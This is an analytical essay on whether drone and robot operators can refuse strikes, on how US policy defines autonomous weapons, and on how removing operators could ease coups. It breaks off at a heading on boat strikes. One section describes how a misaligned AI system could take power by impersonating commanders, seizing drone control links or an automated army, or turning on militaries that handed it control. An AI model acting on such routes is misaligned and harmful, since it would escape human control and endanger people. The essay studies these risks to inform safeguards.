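# Remote operators of drones and uncrewed vehicles: their power to refuse a strike, and the pressures removing them

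## How a remotely operated weapon works and which steps need a person

A remotely operated weapon is an armed aircraft, ground vehicle or boat with nobody aboard. A person controls it over a radio, satellite or cable link, which is called teleoperation. The United States has flown armed aircraft this way since the early 2000s. The practice has spread much further in Ukraine. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides.

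A remotely operated weapon does nothing lethal until a person at the controls acts, and that person can refuse. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human action. How much the operator's ability to refuse matters depends first on how a strike is carried out, because it has several steps, different people perform them, and software already performs some.

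### The vehicle, the link, the station and the crew

Every remotely operated system has a vehicle with cameras and a weapon, a control station that displays the video, a link that carries video to the station and commands to the vehicle, and a crew.

The US Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper is a large, expensive propeller drone with a 66-foot wingspan and a ceiling of 50,000 feet. It carries laser-guided Hellfire missiles and guided bombs. Daylight, infrared and low-light cameras send back video, and a laser mounted with them can mark a target for a missile to home in on. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020) lists a basic crew of a pilot, who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and an enlisted sensor operator, who works the sensors and weapons. Both usually sit in the United States. A ground station near the battlefield handles take-off and landing over a direct radio link,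 and the home crew fly the rest of the mission by satellite. Reapers can now also take off and land automatically, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*, so this division of labour is becoming outdated.

An FPV (first-person-view) drone is at the cheap end of the price range. It is small, most often a quadcopter with nine- or ten-inch propellers, and it usually carries explosives into the target and destroys itself there. Ukrainian companies built more than 1.5 million of them in 2024, according to CSIS's 2025 study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and usually flies it from close to the front line, according to a glossary of the drone war in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The link is normally radio, which an enemy can jam. Some drones trail a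 fibre-optic cable instead, which an enemy can't jam. *Fiber-optic drones show profound limits of ‘cutting-edge’ weapons*, an article from the University of Georgia, treats this as an admission of how fragile the radio link is.

A drone strike takes more than a pilot. CSIS counts three to six people for a single FPV strike: the pilot, someone who monitors the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. British practice looks similar, with a commander and three or four operators, according to *Crash and burn* in Soldier, the British Army's magazine. Euromaidan Press' *Two targets and ammo with one drone* describes a Ukrainian crew of a pilot, a navigator, a technician and a sapper that hunts trucks far behind the front.

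On the teams that the drone maker RSI Europe describes, the navigator leads. He takes target data from an operations centre and guides the pilot to the target with spoken directions such as "behind the building". The pilot may never see the target directly, so he may not be the person judging whom to kill.

Armed ground robots work the same way, on wheels or tracks. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi north of Kharkiv, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones and no infantry. The ground vehicles' tasks included mine clearance and direct fire, and some carried machine guns. People operated the robots manually from a distance, according to the 2025 CSIS study. Uncrewed armed boats also depend on a continuous link to an operator.

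### One strike, step by step

Seven steps are enough to show where the people are: find, identify, select, authorise, release, guide and hit.

*Cleared hot*, Thompson's 2017 US Air Force account, follows Reaper crews through the steps of a strike. Most of their strikes are "dynamic", meaning that the target turns up during the mission rather than being listed beforehand. The pilot and sensor operator find the target on their video and notify a joint terminal attack controller, who directs aircraft onto targets for the ground force. The controller reports it to the ground force commander. A specialist estimates the likely damage to people and property nearby, and a military lawyer checks whether the strike complies with the law of war. If the commander judges the target valid and the expected damage acceptable, he asks the first one-star officer in his chain of command for approval. The controller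 then gives the crew a standard briefing and clearance to attack.

The pilot squeezes the trigger only at that point. The sensor operator keeps the laser's crosshairs on the target while the missile homes in on the laser spot. The whole sequence takes a few minutes to several hours.

A crew can stop an attack before or after the missile is released. Before release, the pilot can hold fire. After release, the sensor operator can move the laser to a patch of ground where the missile will do no harm. In Thompson's account, the controller orders the abort in both cases and the crew carries it out. Mechanically, though, nothing forces the pilot to pull the trigger or the sensor operator to keep the laser on the target.

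The length of the second chance depends on the missile's flight time. Clausen's *MQ-1 airstrike stops car bomb* describes the crew of a Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, who noticed an armoured vehicle driving towards some 800 coalition and Iraqi troops. They took under two minutes to decide to fire. The calls in the control station were "Cleared hot" (permission to fire), "Lasing target", "Rifle" (missile away), "25 seconds" and "Splash" (impact). A person was still steering the missile for roughly those 25 seconds. Both accounts come from the unit's public affairs office, so they describe the procedure working as designed.

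In an FPV strike, fewer people carry out the same steps. A reconnaissance drone finds the target, the navigator or a colleague identifies it on a screen, and the commander decides whether to strike. Release is barely a separate step, because the drone is itself the munition and the pilot attacks by flying it into someone. In the Times' *Inside Ukraine's deadly drone war*, a co-pilot urges his pilot on ("Yes, yes, yes!") until the drone kills a Russian soldier, who is standing in the video with a rifle in his hand. The pilot could have turned the drone away until about the last second, as long as the video feed held.

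Who may decide to strike is less settled for an FPV drone than for a Reaper. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, separates how to train soldiers to fly FPV drones from who has the authority, in law and in doctrine, to strike with one, and finds a gap in doctrine on that authority.

Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a weapon through the final part of its flight without the operator. Ukrainian firms sell it as a module, usually smaller than a bar of soap, that contains a chip with the software and sometimes a camera. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software then steers the weapon to it without further input.

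| Step | Reaper with a laser-guided missile | FPV drone flown by hand | FPV drone with terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Crew, on video | Crew of a reconnaissance drone | Crew of a reconnaissance drone |
| Identify | Crew and ground controller | Navigator or feed operator | The same people, sometimes with recognition software |
| Select | Ground commander, after legal and damage checks | Commander | Commander; the pilot marks the target |
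| Authorise | One-star officer, through the ground controller | Commander | Commander |
| Release | Pilot | Pilot, by starting the final run | Pilot, by handing over to the software |
| Guide | Sensor operator holds the laser; missile follows | Pilot | Software |
| Hit | Missile | Pilot flies the drone in | Software flies the drone in |

### Who selects, not who flies

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is the best-known attempt to classify these weapons. It replaced a 2012 version, and in June 2026 the White House ordered another update.

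The directive's glossary has no entry for "teleoperated". The nearest is "remotely operated platform", one "actively controlled by an operator who is not physically on the platform". That describes the vehicle and leaves the weapon out. The weapon categories run along a different line:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one "intended to only engage" particular targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
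- An autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" once somebody has activated it.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a kind of autonomous weapon. It needs no further input to attack, but an operator can step in and end the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous therefore depends on the third step of the strike, not on how the aircraft is flown. Being able to land itself does not bring a Reaper any closer to being an autonomous weapon. A drone flown by software from take-off to impact is still semi-autonomous if a person selected the target.

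In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the final approach, as long as the operator decides what to attack. Because software may time the shot, a weapon can count as semi-autonomous even if nobody pulls a trigger at the moment it fires.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous therefore depends largely on what "select" means. The U.S. Department of Defense defines it as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. An operator who marks four tanks by a treeline has selected them, but if the operator sends a drone to look for tanks of that model, the drone selects the target and the weapon is autonomous. The department requires three senior officials to approve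 many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but it exempts purely semi-autonomous weapons from that review.

It is unclear how the directive classifies an ordinary hand-flown drone. Human Rights Watch (2023), in a critique that calls the directive inadequate, gives remotely operated armed drones as its example of semi-autonomous weapons. But the directive does not apply to munitions that the operator guides manually, such as laser-guided and wire-guided ones. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) had the same exemption. Read literally, this exempts a Reaper's Hellfire from the policy. It also seems to exempt an FPV drone that a pilot flies by hand to impact, most obviously when the drone is on a fibre-optic cable. Adding a guidance module to the same drone brings it under the policy. The exemption makes some sense, since a weapon with no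 autonomy hardly needs a policy on autonomy, and Human Rights Watch's label may still suit the Reaper as a whole system, including the aircraft and its software.

### The drone that has lost its pilot

If an FPV pilot marks a tank from a kilometre away and jamming then cuts the signal, the drone can fly on by itself and hit the tank.

By the directive's text, this is a semi-autonomous weapon, because the operator selected an individual target and the list of permitted functions includes terminal guidance onto a selected target. It remains in that category after the signal is lost, even though the pilot can no longer turn the drone away. A Reaper's sensor operator, by contrast, can still make the missile miss while it is in the air. A person has chosen the target of any semi-autonomous weapon, but there may be nobody who can still call off the strike.

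Sources classify this case differently. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses it under autonomous weapons, as "last mile" autonomy, but adds that such systems are often not "properly" autonomous, because the software is a fail-safe for when direct control breaks down. The paper puts anti-ship missiles that pick out one vessel from several in the same group. Under the Pentagon's wording, such a missile could be semi-autonomous if an operator had selected that particular flotilla.

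The directive's wording leaves room for this dispute. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that *can* select targets and a semi-autonomous weapon as one *intended* to engage only what a person selected, so the same machine can meet both descriptions. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can recognise and track targets and carry out an entire mission, yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call to engage or abort. Tan concludes that a weapon is autonomous partly because somebody chose to let it be. That seems right as a reading of the directive, and it means an outsider cannot tell which category a drone belongs to by looking at it.

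Small changes to the example of the marked tank can make it unclear whether a person selected the target. Suppose smoke hides the tank, the software loses its lock, and a few seconds later it locks onto a tank. If that is a different tank, the machine selected it, and the pilot has no way of knowing. Tan describes a larger case in Just Security, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is uncertain whether the original selection covers each tank the swarm then hunts down. Under the directive, a whole class or model of tank cannot be a "specific target group", but the directive does not specify how tightly bounded a group has to be, or whether a formation that has broken up is still one.

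Missiles that lock on only after launch raise the same problem. When crews select a target for one, they must partly predict what its seeker will find. The U.S. Department of Defense counts these missiles as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximise the chance that only the selected targets will be in view when the seeker switches on.

Real cases are even less clear, because outsiders seldom know what the operator did. A UN report in 2021 described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya that engaged retreating forces with no data link to an operator. Some analysts called the weapon fully autonomous, but its manufacturer, STM, disputes that. The strongest candidate for a fully autonomous weapon is Russia's V2U, which can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator involved. CSIS is unclear even about this case, writing in one place in its 2026 brief that nobody has fielded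 true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon at the time of the CSIS study in 2025, and Ukrainian sources often used "autonomous" for anything without a crew.

The CSIS brief argues that the directive should treat command software, rather than the drone, as the autonomous weapon system if the software can combine the sensor feeds, select a target and direct a weapon at it without further human intervention. A simple guided munition would then be part of an autonomous weapon whenever such software aimed and launched it, even though the munition cannot select a target itself.

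## What a refusal point is and why it could matter for seizures of power

A refusal point is a step in the use of force that requires a particular person to act, so that person can stop or delay it by refusing. A Reaper strike has several, including the steps where a one-star officer approves the strike, the pilot pulls the trigger, and the sensor operator aims the laser.

Some of these steps are harder to bypass than others. The officer's approval can hold up a strike only because the crew wait for it, and a crew that had joined a conspiracy could fire without it. There is also a physical obstacle, since the missile stays on the wing until somebody pulls the trigger. The difference hardly matters in ordinary operations, but it matters in a coup because the plotters have already decided to ignore the rules that require the officer's approval.

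A refusal point can also lie far from any trigger. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was responsible for notifying his leaders if the early-warning system detected American nuclear missiles. It showed five, one after another. Petrov distrusted the system and correctly declared a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, treat this as an act of disobedience and ask whether military AI systems can allow anything like it. Petrov was guarding against a mistake, though, and to prevent a coup, a refusal has to withstand someone who gave the order deliberately.

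A safety interlock is a device that keeps a weapon from firing until some condition is met, for example that a missile has travelled a safe distance from its aircraft. It differs from a refusal point because it works the same way for a lawful order and a criminal one, whereas a pilot can ask who gave the order and why.

It is also not enough that someone will be held responsible afterwards. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop* that as weapons become more autonomous, human authority moves to the earlier stages of design, programming and authorisation, and spreads across designers, commanders and operators until it is hard to attribute an outcome to anyone. Even where a court could identify the guilty person, the leaders of a successful coup tend to control the courts.

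A supervisor is not a refusal point if the strike goes ahead when he does nothing, even if he has a button that would stop it. The supervisor who only watches is the easiest to mistake for a refusal point because he may sit at the same console as an operator and see the same video.

An autonomous weapon still has one refusal point, because somebody has to activate it. But that person may be plotting the seizure of power, and their consent covers every strike that follows, even though they give it before anyone knows who the targets will be.

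### The coup argument

The worry that armed machines could free rulers from their dependence on soldiers is not new. Human Rights Watch (2012) warned that autocrats could turn fully autonomous weapons on their own people, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that an army of robot soldiers might tempt leaders to take over the government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the fullest statement in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. It covers much more than weapons, including AI systems with secret loyalties and exclusive access to superhuman strategic advice. Applied to drone operators, the part about soldiers comes to four premises:

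1. Anyone who wants to seize or hold power by force needs many people to cooperate.
2. Some of those people would refuse.
3. Getting round their refusal is costly.
4. Weapons that select and engage targets by themselves do not need their cooperation.

If all four hold, replacing operators with autonomous weapons makes it easier to take a country by force and to keep it.

### How many people a coup needs

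Political scientists have long observed that rulers both need and fear their own soldiers and police, a point that *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) takes from Milan Svolik. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains that a ruler cannot antagonise the police and army too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because they could then overthrow him or stand aside while others do.

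The number of active participants can be tiny, however. Forethought cites coups in which 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon, 60 troops removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. It argues that these apparent counterexamples to the first premise succeeded because the rest of the armed forces did not intervene, whether from fear of bloodshed, confusion about what was happening, or inertia.

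That only partly supports the premise that a seizure of power needs many people. A soldier who stays in barracks while ten others storm the palace is not a refusal point, because the coup can go ahead without him. The seizure itself often does not need many people, and a handful of willing drone crews might be enough.

The premise is much stronger for holding power than for seizing it, because a regime then needs people to patrol, arrest and if necessary shoot for years. Holding power also depends on what the public expects those people to do. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who points out that the threat of automated violence could keep a tyrant in power with little or no shooting. Protesters who face human operators can at least hope that some operators won't fire.

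### Whether operators would refuse

The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but does not oblige them to. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) base their case against autonomous weapons on this freedom to hold fire. They retell George Orwell's story of an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War who ran along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because of the trousers. Shany and Shereshevsky think this freedom is part of human dignity and worth keeping even if machines would follow the law better than soldiers do. The coup argument depends instead on people refusing for reasons nobody can predict, which makes them hard to plan around.

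The obvious objection is that soldiers mostly obey. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all carried out by people. In Chile, enough people obeyed their commanders to make possible both the 1973 coup and the repression after it. The armed forces overthrew an elected president six months after his coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36 to 44 percent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the 17 years of military dictatorship that followed, in which tens of thousands of people were reportedly tortured and thousands reportedly killed.

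Heller (2023), a legal scholar, also argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a soldier who doesn't exist, one who sees accurately, reasons well and feels no fear or anger. He is writing about compliance with the law of war, at which he expects machines to become better than people. But the biases and negative emotions he lists could also lead a frightened 20-year-old soldier to fire on a crowd.

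Defenders of the second premise can concede most of this, because they only need some operators to refuse and plotters to be unsure which ones will. A plotter who wants to use a drone squadron has to sound out its crews beforehand, and each approach to the wrong person may expose the plot. Even operators who would obey are a problem, because the plotter can't be certain that they will. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) identifies the number of conspirators needed as the main change. Traditional coups need many, while a coup run with highly advanced AI might need only a small group.

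It is much less clear how often drone operators would refuse an illegitimate order. Discover's *How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?* describes one case in which a crew member halted a strike with minutes to spare, but he did so because he doubted that the men on his screen were Taliban, not because he questioned anyone's right to give the order.

### Deceiving or replacing the operator

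Suppose some operators would refuse. Plotters can still lie to them or find others.

An episode on Forethought's list of refusals shows how someone who refuses an order can be replaced. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the third in line carried out the order the same evening. The refusals did not stop the dismissal, but they caused a public uproar, and Nixon was out of office within ten months. An operator who refuses to fire may similarly delay a strike and signal to everyone else that something is wrong.

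Deception may be the greater weakness. Forethought imagines officers hacking an AI advice system on which most of the military relies, so that it tells everyone at once that a coup has broad support and is already over. Few people would risk their lives to resist a coup they believe is over. Remote operators are especially easy to fool because almost everything they know about a target reaches them through a screen. A commander can tell a crew that a convoy belongs to rebels, and the crew can't go there to check.

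Still, several people in each of many crews have to believe the lie. If the coup is in their own country, they have families there and hear other accounts of events. A false story might last long enough for an opening strike on a cabinet meeting, but it seems less likely to last through months of attacks on demonstrators.

How hard it is to replace an operator depends heavily on the machine. If the pilot of a hand-flown FPV drone refuses, the drone is useless until another trained pilot takes over. Anduril's Altius drones, by contrast, wait for an operator's final approval only because somebody chose to set them up that way. If the operator's approval is only a software setting, a plotter who controls the software can get around a refusal by changing the setting. The third premise is therefore weaker for more capable drones.

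### What an autonomous force would still need

Drones that choose their own targets still need people to arm, charge and repair them. Forethought argued in an April 2025 report that AI and robots could eventually do this work too, but in a scenario where AI surpasses top human experts, which the report placed far beyond the systems of the day. Until then, an autonomous force needs ground crews, and some of their members are refusal points because someone has to fit the explosives. They are poor refusal points, however, because a technician who loads drones in a depot may not know where they are going, unlike a pilot, who watches the target until the end.

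A different objection is that the machines themselves might refuse. Some developers design AI systems to decline orders that would concentrate power illegitimately, and *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* notes that Anthropic's Claude is one example. Forethought wants military AI systems to do the same, but sees several reasons why they might not. Armed forces may not trust software to overrule an officer who insists that an order is legal. A head of state may press for weapons that obey both him and the law, with no clear guidance on which comes first. And a plotter with a capable AI adviser could search for the legal argument most likely to make the weapons comply.

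So the fourth premise holds in a weaker form. Autonomous weapons still need human cooperation, but not at the moment when a person can best see what the force is for.

### When refusal blocks lawful defence

An operator who can stop an illegal strike can also stop a legal one. During an invasion, a crew that loses its nerve or sympathises with the enemy could leave a town undefended. Refusal can also help plotters during a coup. If they are marching on parliament, the lawful government may need its drone crews to fire on fellow soldiers, and reluctance to kill them is one reason armies fail to stop coups.

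One reply is that refusal is less likely when soldiers are ordered to fight a foreign army attacking their country than when they are ordered to kill their own citizens, because they generally have stronger reasons to fight the foreign army. This tendency is plausible, but it doesn't help a government whose crews refuse to fire on mutineers.

Forethought tentatively suggests allowing fully autonomous weapons to fire abroad, or at foreign invaders and hostile AI systems at home, but never at a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers would deal with a domestic insurrection. This would keep refusal points where a coup needs force, but give them up where defence needs speed. The weakness is that the same drones would be capable of firing on citizens, and only a rule in their software would prevent it.

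Another of its proposals puts the refusal points higher in the chain of command. Junior officers would each command a small group of autonomous weapons, and a general could direct a large force only through these officers. The weapons could react quickly, but a coup would still require many officers to go along. Rulers already divide their armed forces for a similar reason, a practice that political scientists call counterbalancing.

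### A small group, or an AI system acting for itself

The plotter could also be a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on AI and political power, warns that it is hard to work out which safeguards would help if we treat an AI that serves a dictator and an AI that becomes one as the same threat. The distinction has practical consequences for drone operators.

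A small group of people that relies on teleoperated drones needs an operator's cooperation for every strike. It can offer operators incentives such as money, promotion or a cause, and if its leader is already head of state, its orders come through the normal chain of command and look lawful.

A misaligned AI system has no rank and would presumably have to hide what it is. It could impersonate a commander, pay people who don't know whom they work for, or act through a human leader. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests that such a system could conceivably coordinate something like the Chilean coup remotely, with few warning signs. In that case, operators would still do the killing, and their refusal would matter as much as it does against human plotters.

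But an AI system could also try to take the operators' place, because a drone responds to control signals whether or not a person sent them. If a dozen human conspirators broke into the links of a thousand hand-flown drones, they would still need about a thousand pilots to fly them all at once. An AI system that could fly the drones itself would need no human pilots. Against such a system, teleoperation is only as protective as its encryption and the locks on its control stations. A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable is harder to take over, because the attacker has to reach the cable or the station. Human conspirators who had their own AI pilots would no longer be limited by a shortage of people either.

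With autonomous weapons, an attacker doesn't have to supply pilots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyber-attack on an automated army could give the attacker control of it, not just disable it. Forethought judged that military systems in 2025 were neither autonomous enough nor widespread enough for hacking to bring about a coup.

One of these threats can also follow the other. Forethought notes that plotters might stage a coup with AI systems that only appear to serve them, and rule until those systems seize power. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a path without a coup, in which human operators at first command drone fleets remotely, but militaries then hand over almost all control to AI systems because they direct large groups of drones better and faster. An AI system that later turned against people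 would not have to persuade, deceive or replace any operators, because the militaries would already have removed them.

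## When an operator can genuinely refuse

Keeping an operator at the controls does not guarantee that the operator could refuse. A Reaper pilot can always decline to pull the trigger, in the sense that nobody else moves the pilot's finger. That counts for little if the pilot is wrong about who the target is, would go to prison for declining, or sits near a colleague who will fire instead. A genuine power to refuse a strike requires five conditions:

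1. The operator knows what the strike is, including who the target is and on whose authority the crew would be firing.
2. The operator has time to judge it.
3. The operator has a control that really stops it.
4. The operator can refuse without ruin.
5. Commanders cannot at once replace the operator with someone willing.

### Why each condition matters

Nobody can refuse a crime that looks like an ordinary mission, and more information does not always help. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated the same enemy position. He authorised them to fire, but the position was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos was on the mountain himself, whereas a remote crew has to rely on a video feed and on what other people say about it.

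A drone's video feed can be excellent and still not show whether the target is the right man. *Troops Involved in Boat Strikes Face a 'Moral Injury' Risk, Experts Say* (Philipps, 2025), a New York Times report, describes the experience of Bennet Miller, an Air Force intelligence analyst whose team followed an Afghan man. The command that requested the mission, called "the customer" in military jargon, had said he was a top Taliban financier. The team saw him eating with his family and playing with his children before the customer ordered his death. Within a week the financier's name was back among the targets, because they had killed the wrong man.

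Operators know enough to refuse a strike if they know the fact that would make them object to it. They don't need certainty, which no soldier ever has. A single fact can be enough, such as the target's nationality, but often no camera can show it.

Time matters for a similar reason. Khan (2021), in a New York Times investigation based on Pentagon assessments of possible civilian deaths, found that strikes identified and carried out within minutes or hours made up the overwhelming majority of the air war against Islamic State. Sometimes the military had recorded only seconds of video beforehand. In a few seconds, an operator may notice a child walking into view, but doesn't have time to ask who wants this person dead and why, unless they have thought about it in advance.

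The third condition excludes people who can object to a strike but cannot stop it. An analyst may know far more about the target than the pilot and raise objections with everyone in the operations centre, but the pilot can still fire.

The condition that refusal must not ruin the operator is harder to defend, because some people refuse even though it ruins them, and their refusals are as genuine as anyone's. But a safeguard that works only when somebody is ready to lose a career, a pension and perhaps their freedom will seldom work. Refusal should still have some consequences, since crews could otherwise walk away from lawful missions that other soldiers' lives depend on. The condition therefore allows consequences that an ordinary officer with a mortgage could bear.

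Replacement is the only one of the five that depends on other people's willingness. Even if an operator has full information and enough time to think, controls the weapon and faces no punishment, refusing will not prevent the strike if the pilot on the next shift agrees to fire.

The more time an operator has to consider refusing a strike, the more time the commander has to find a replacement. When a target will be in view for only three minutes, the operator can hardly think, but the commander would struggle to find another crew. If the strike is planned over several months, the operator can reflect on it, but the commander can also find someone else.

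### Lawful orders and clearly unlawful ones

American service members commit a crime if they wilfully disobey a lawful command, but they also have a duty to refuse "clearly illegal orders to commit violations of the law of war". The *Fact Sheet* from the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, takes the first rule from the Manual for Courts-Martial and the second from the Defense Department's Law of War Manual. A military judge decides whether an order was lawful, but only after the pilot has had to decide whether to obey it.

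In the watchdog group's summary, a third rule is that obeying unlawful orders is no defence. The Manual for Courts-Martial is more lenient, giving a soldier who followed unlawful orders a defence unless he knew they were unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. The manual also allows a court to infer that an order to perform a military duty was lawful, unless it was patently illegal.

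Obeying is the safer choice when an order is neither plainly lawful nor plainly criminal. A pilot who carries out a doubtful order probably has a defence if it turns out to be illegal, but a pilot who refuses one probably has no defence if it turns out to be legal. Brenner Fissell, a law professor who helps run the Orders Project, which connects troops with independent lawyers, told Philipps that someone who refuses would likely face charges immediately. He said a judge might eventually agree with them, but by then they would have lost their job and become an outcast. The chain of command that gave the order also leads the prosecution. The Project On Government Oversight wants Congress to move such cases outside the chain of command, as Congress has already done for sexual assault.

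Some orders are illegal on their face. The Law of War Manual's examples include orders to give no quarter (leave no survivors) and orders to fire on the shipwrecked. A drone crew can tell from the video alone that people are clinging to wreckage. But most disputes over remote strikes depend on facts and legal reasoning that the crew never see.

The killing of Anwar al-Awlaki is the clearest example. He was a radical cleric and an American citizen, originally from New Mexico. In September 2011 an American drone fired on his vehicle in Yemen and killed him. Alabama Public Radio's *Holder Acknowledges U.S. Citizens Killed In Drone Strikes* (2013) reported that the attorney general told Congress that year that the government had targeted him deliberately. The government argued that it could kill a citizen abroad who was an operational terrorist leader, posed an imminent threat and could not feasibly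 be captured. An operator could not see from the air whether those conditions were met, and the Justice Department's legal memo was secret.

The crew could not have relied on a court to settle the matter either. Judge John Bates refused to intervene in al-Awlaki's case and ruled that a president's decision to kill a citizen overseas is sometimes "judicially unreviewable", according to MPR News' *Killing Americans* (2011). A major in a control station in New Mexico could hardly be expected to decide before take-off whether the government could lawfully kill al-Awlaki when a federal judge would not.

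Operators also have little independent legal advice. A military lawyer reviews a strike on behalf of the command, and the crew mostly learn just the result. According to Just Security, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the senior military lawyers of the Army and the Air Force with less experienced National Guard officers. Outside lawyers at the Orders Project advise callers on how to document pressure and which questions to ask, but they don't say whether an order is lawful.

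An order to fire on a parliament would be much easier to judge if the crew knew the building on the screen was the parliament.

### Major Rynearson refuses a mission

Richard Rynearson was an Air Force major who flew Reapers from Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico. He had joined in 1996, served in Kosovo and Afghanistan, and won a Distinguished Flying Cross as co-pilot of a gunship on the opening night of the Iraq War. In 2011 he was five years from retirement. The fullest account of what he did next is theiceman's Substack article *Trump Says Urging Troops to Refuse Illegal Orders Is “Sedition”*. It draws on Rynearson's public statements and on military records he posted online, so it is largely his side of the story.

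At a pre-mission briefing, Rynearson learned that the target was an American citizen. He refused on the spot, saying the mission violated the Constitution, which forbids the government to take a person's life without due process of law. The others in the room thought he was joking. He had been thinking about it for some time, because he knew such missions existed and had hoped his squadron would never get one.

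His commanders at first left him off the schedule for that mission. If other commanders handle refusals as quietly, few refusals will become public. Then the leadership changed, and a new commander ordered him, in front of a witness, to take part. He refused again. On September 23 he received the order in writing and refused in writing.

The Air Force suspended Rynearson's security clearance five months after his first refusal and gave him an office job with little to do. He could have been dismissed, or court-martialed and imprisoned if a court found the order lawful. Without a clearance, he could not get legal advice from his assigned military lawyer. Jeh Johnson, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, visited the squadron to persuade its members, in Rynearson's words, that it was "lawful to assassinate Americans". Rynearson could not attend because he had no clearance. His commanding officer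 insisted that the order was lawful but showed him nothing to support that.

The mission went ahead without him. He has never named the target, but the dates and his comments suggest it was al-Awlaki, who died on September 30, a week after the written order. According to *Hunter Killer*, a book co-written by a drone pilot involved in the operation, another pilot at Cannon flew the drone. It was a Predator rather than a Reaper, so the crew may not have come from Rynearson's squadron. The missile also killed Samir Khan, another American.

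Rynearson offered his resignation on October 31, 2011, knowing that he would lose his retirement benefits. He wrote that he was no pacifist and had done things in combat that he considered immoral, because he understood them to be legal. The Air Force refused his resignation. A 2012 review concluded that he was not a security risk and noted that nobody had charged or punished him for disobeying a lawful order. It did not decide whether the order had been lawful. He got his clearance back, returned to the cockpit and retired honourably in 2016.

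He came closer to meeting the conditions than almost anyone. He had months to think, he controlled his own aircraft, and he knew the one fact that mattered to him, though not the evidence against the target. He also escaped ruin, but he could not have known he would, and he later told law students that "you have to be willing to lose it all". He had no way to stop his commanders from using somebody else.

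The operation to kill al-Awlaki didn't depend on Brandon Bryant either, a drone sensor operator who had watched him in Yemen. Bryant also took no part in the killing, but for a different reason. He wrote in *Letter to the Editor from former US Air Force Airman* that he had left a few weeks before the first attempt on al-Awlaki's life.

### The pilots who declined to bomb for Talon Anvil

Talon Anvil was a secret cell of the US Army's Delta Force that chose targets in Syria between 2014 and 2019. It worked around the clock in three shifts and ordered tens of thousands of strikes. According to The Week, the highest-ranking enlisted Delta operator on duty, often a sergeant, had the authority to order a strike. The cell could use its own armed drones or call in crewed aircraft. People who worked with it told the New York Times that it frequently sidestepped procedures meant to protect civilians.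 Its victims included farmers harvesting their fields and children playing in the street.

The cell's partners in the military and the CIA complained to their superiors, who ignored them, according to Democracy Now! (2021). These partners knew a good deal but did not control the weapons. Pilots over Syria did, and the New York Times reported in December 2021 that some of them at times refused to drop their bombs.

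Those pilots seem to have been in cockpits over Syria, not in control stations in the United States, so the case is only indirect evidence about remote operators. A pilot can see that an area is full of houses, but these pilots depended on the cell to tell them who was inside. Most strikes were arranged in minutes or hours, so they had little time. It is unclear what consequences they faced for refusing.

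It is also unclear whether targets were bombed anyway after a pilot refused. A pilot who turned away from a moving car may have saved the people in it, because the car might be gone before another aircraft arrived, but a house could still be bombed on the next shift. Talon Anvil had its own drones and could call on other aircraft, so it did not need any particular pilot, and the refusals did not end its campaign.

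### The boat strikes

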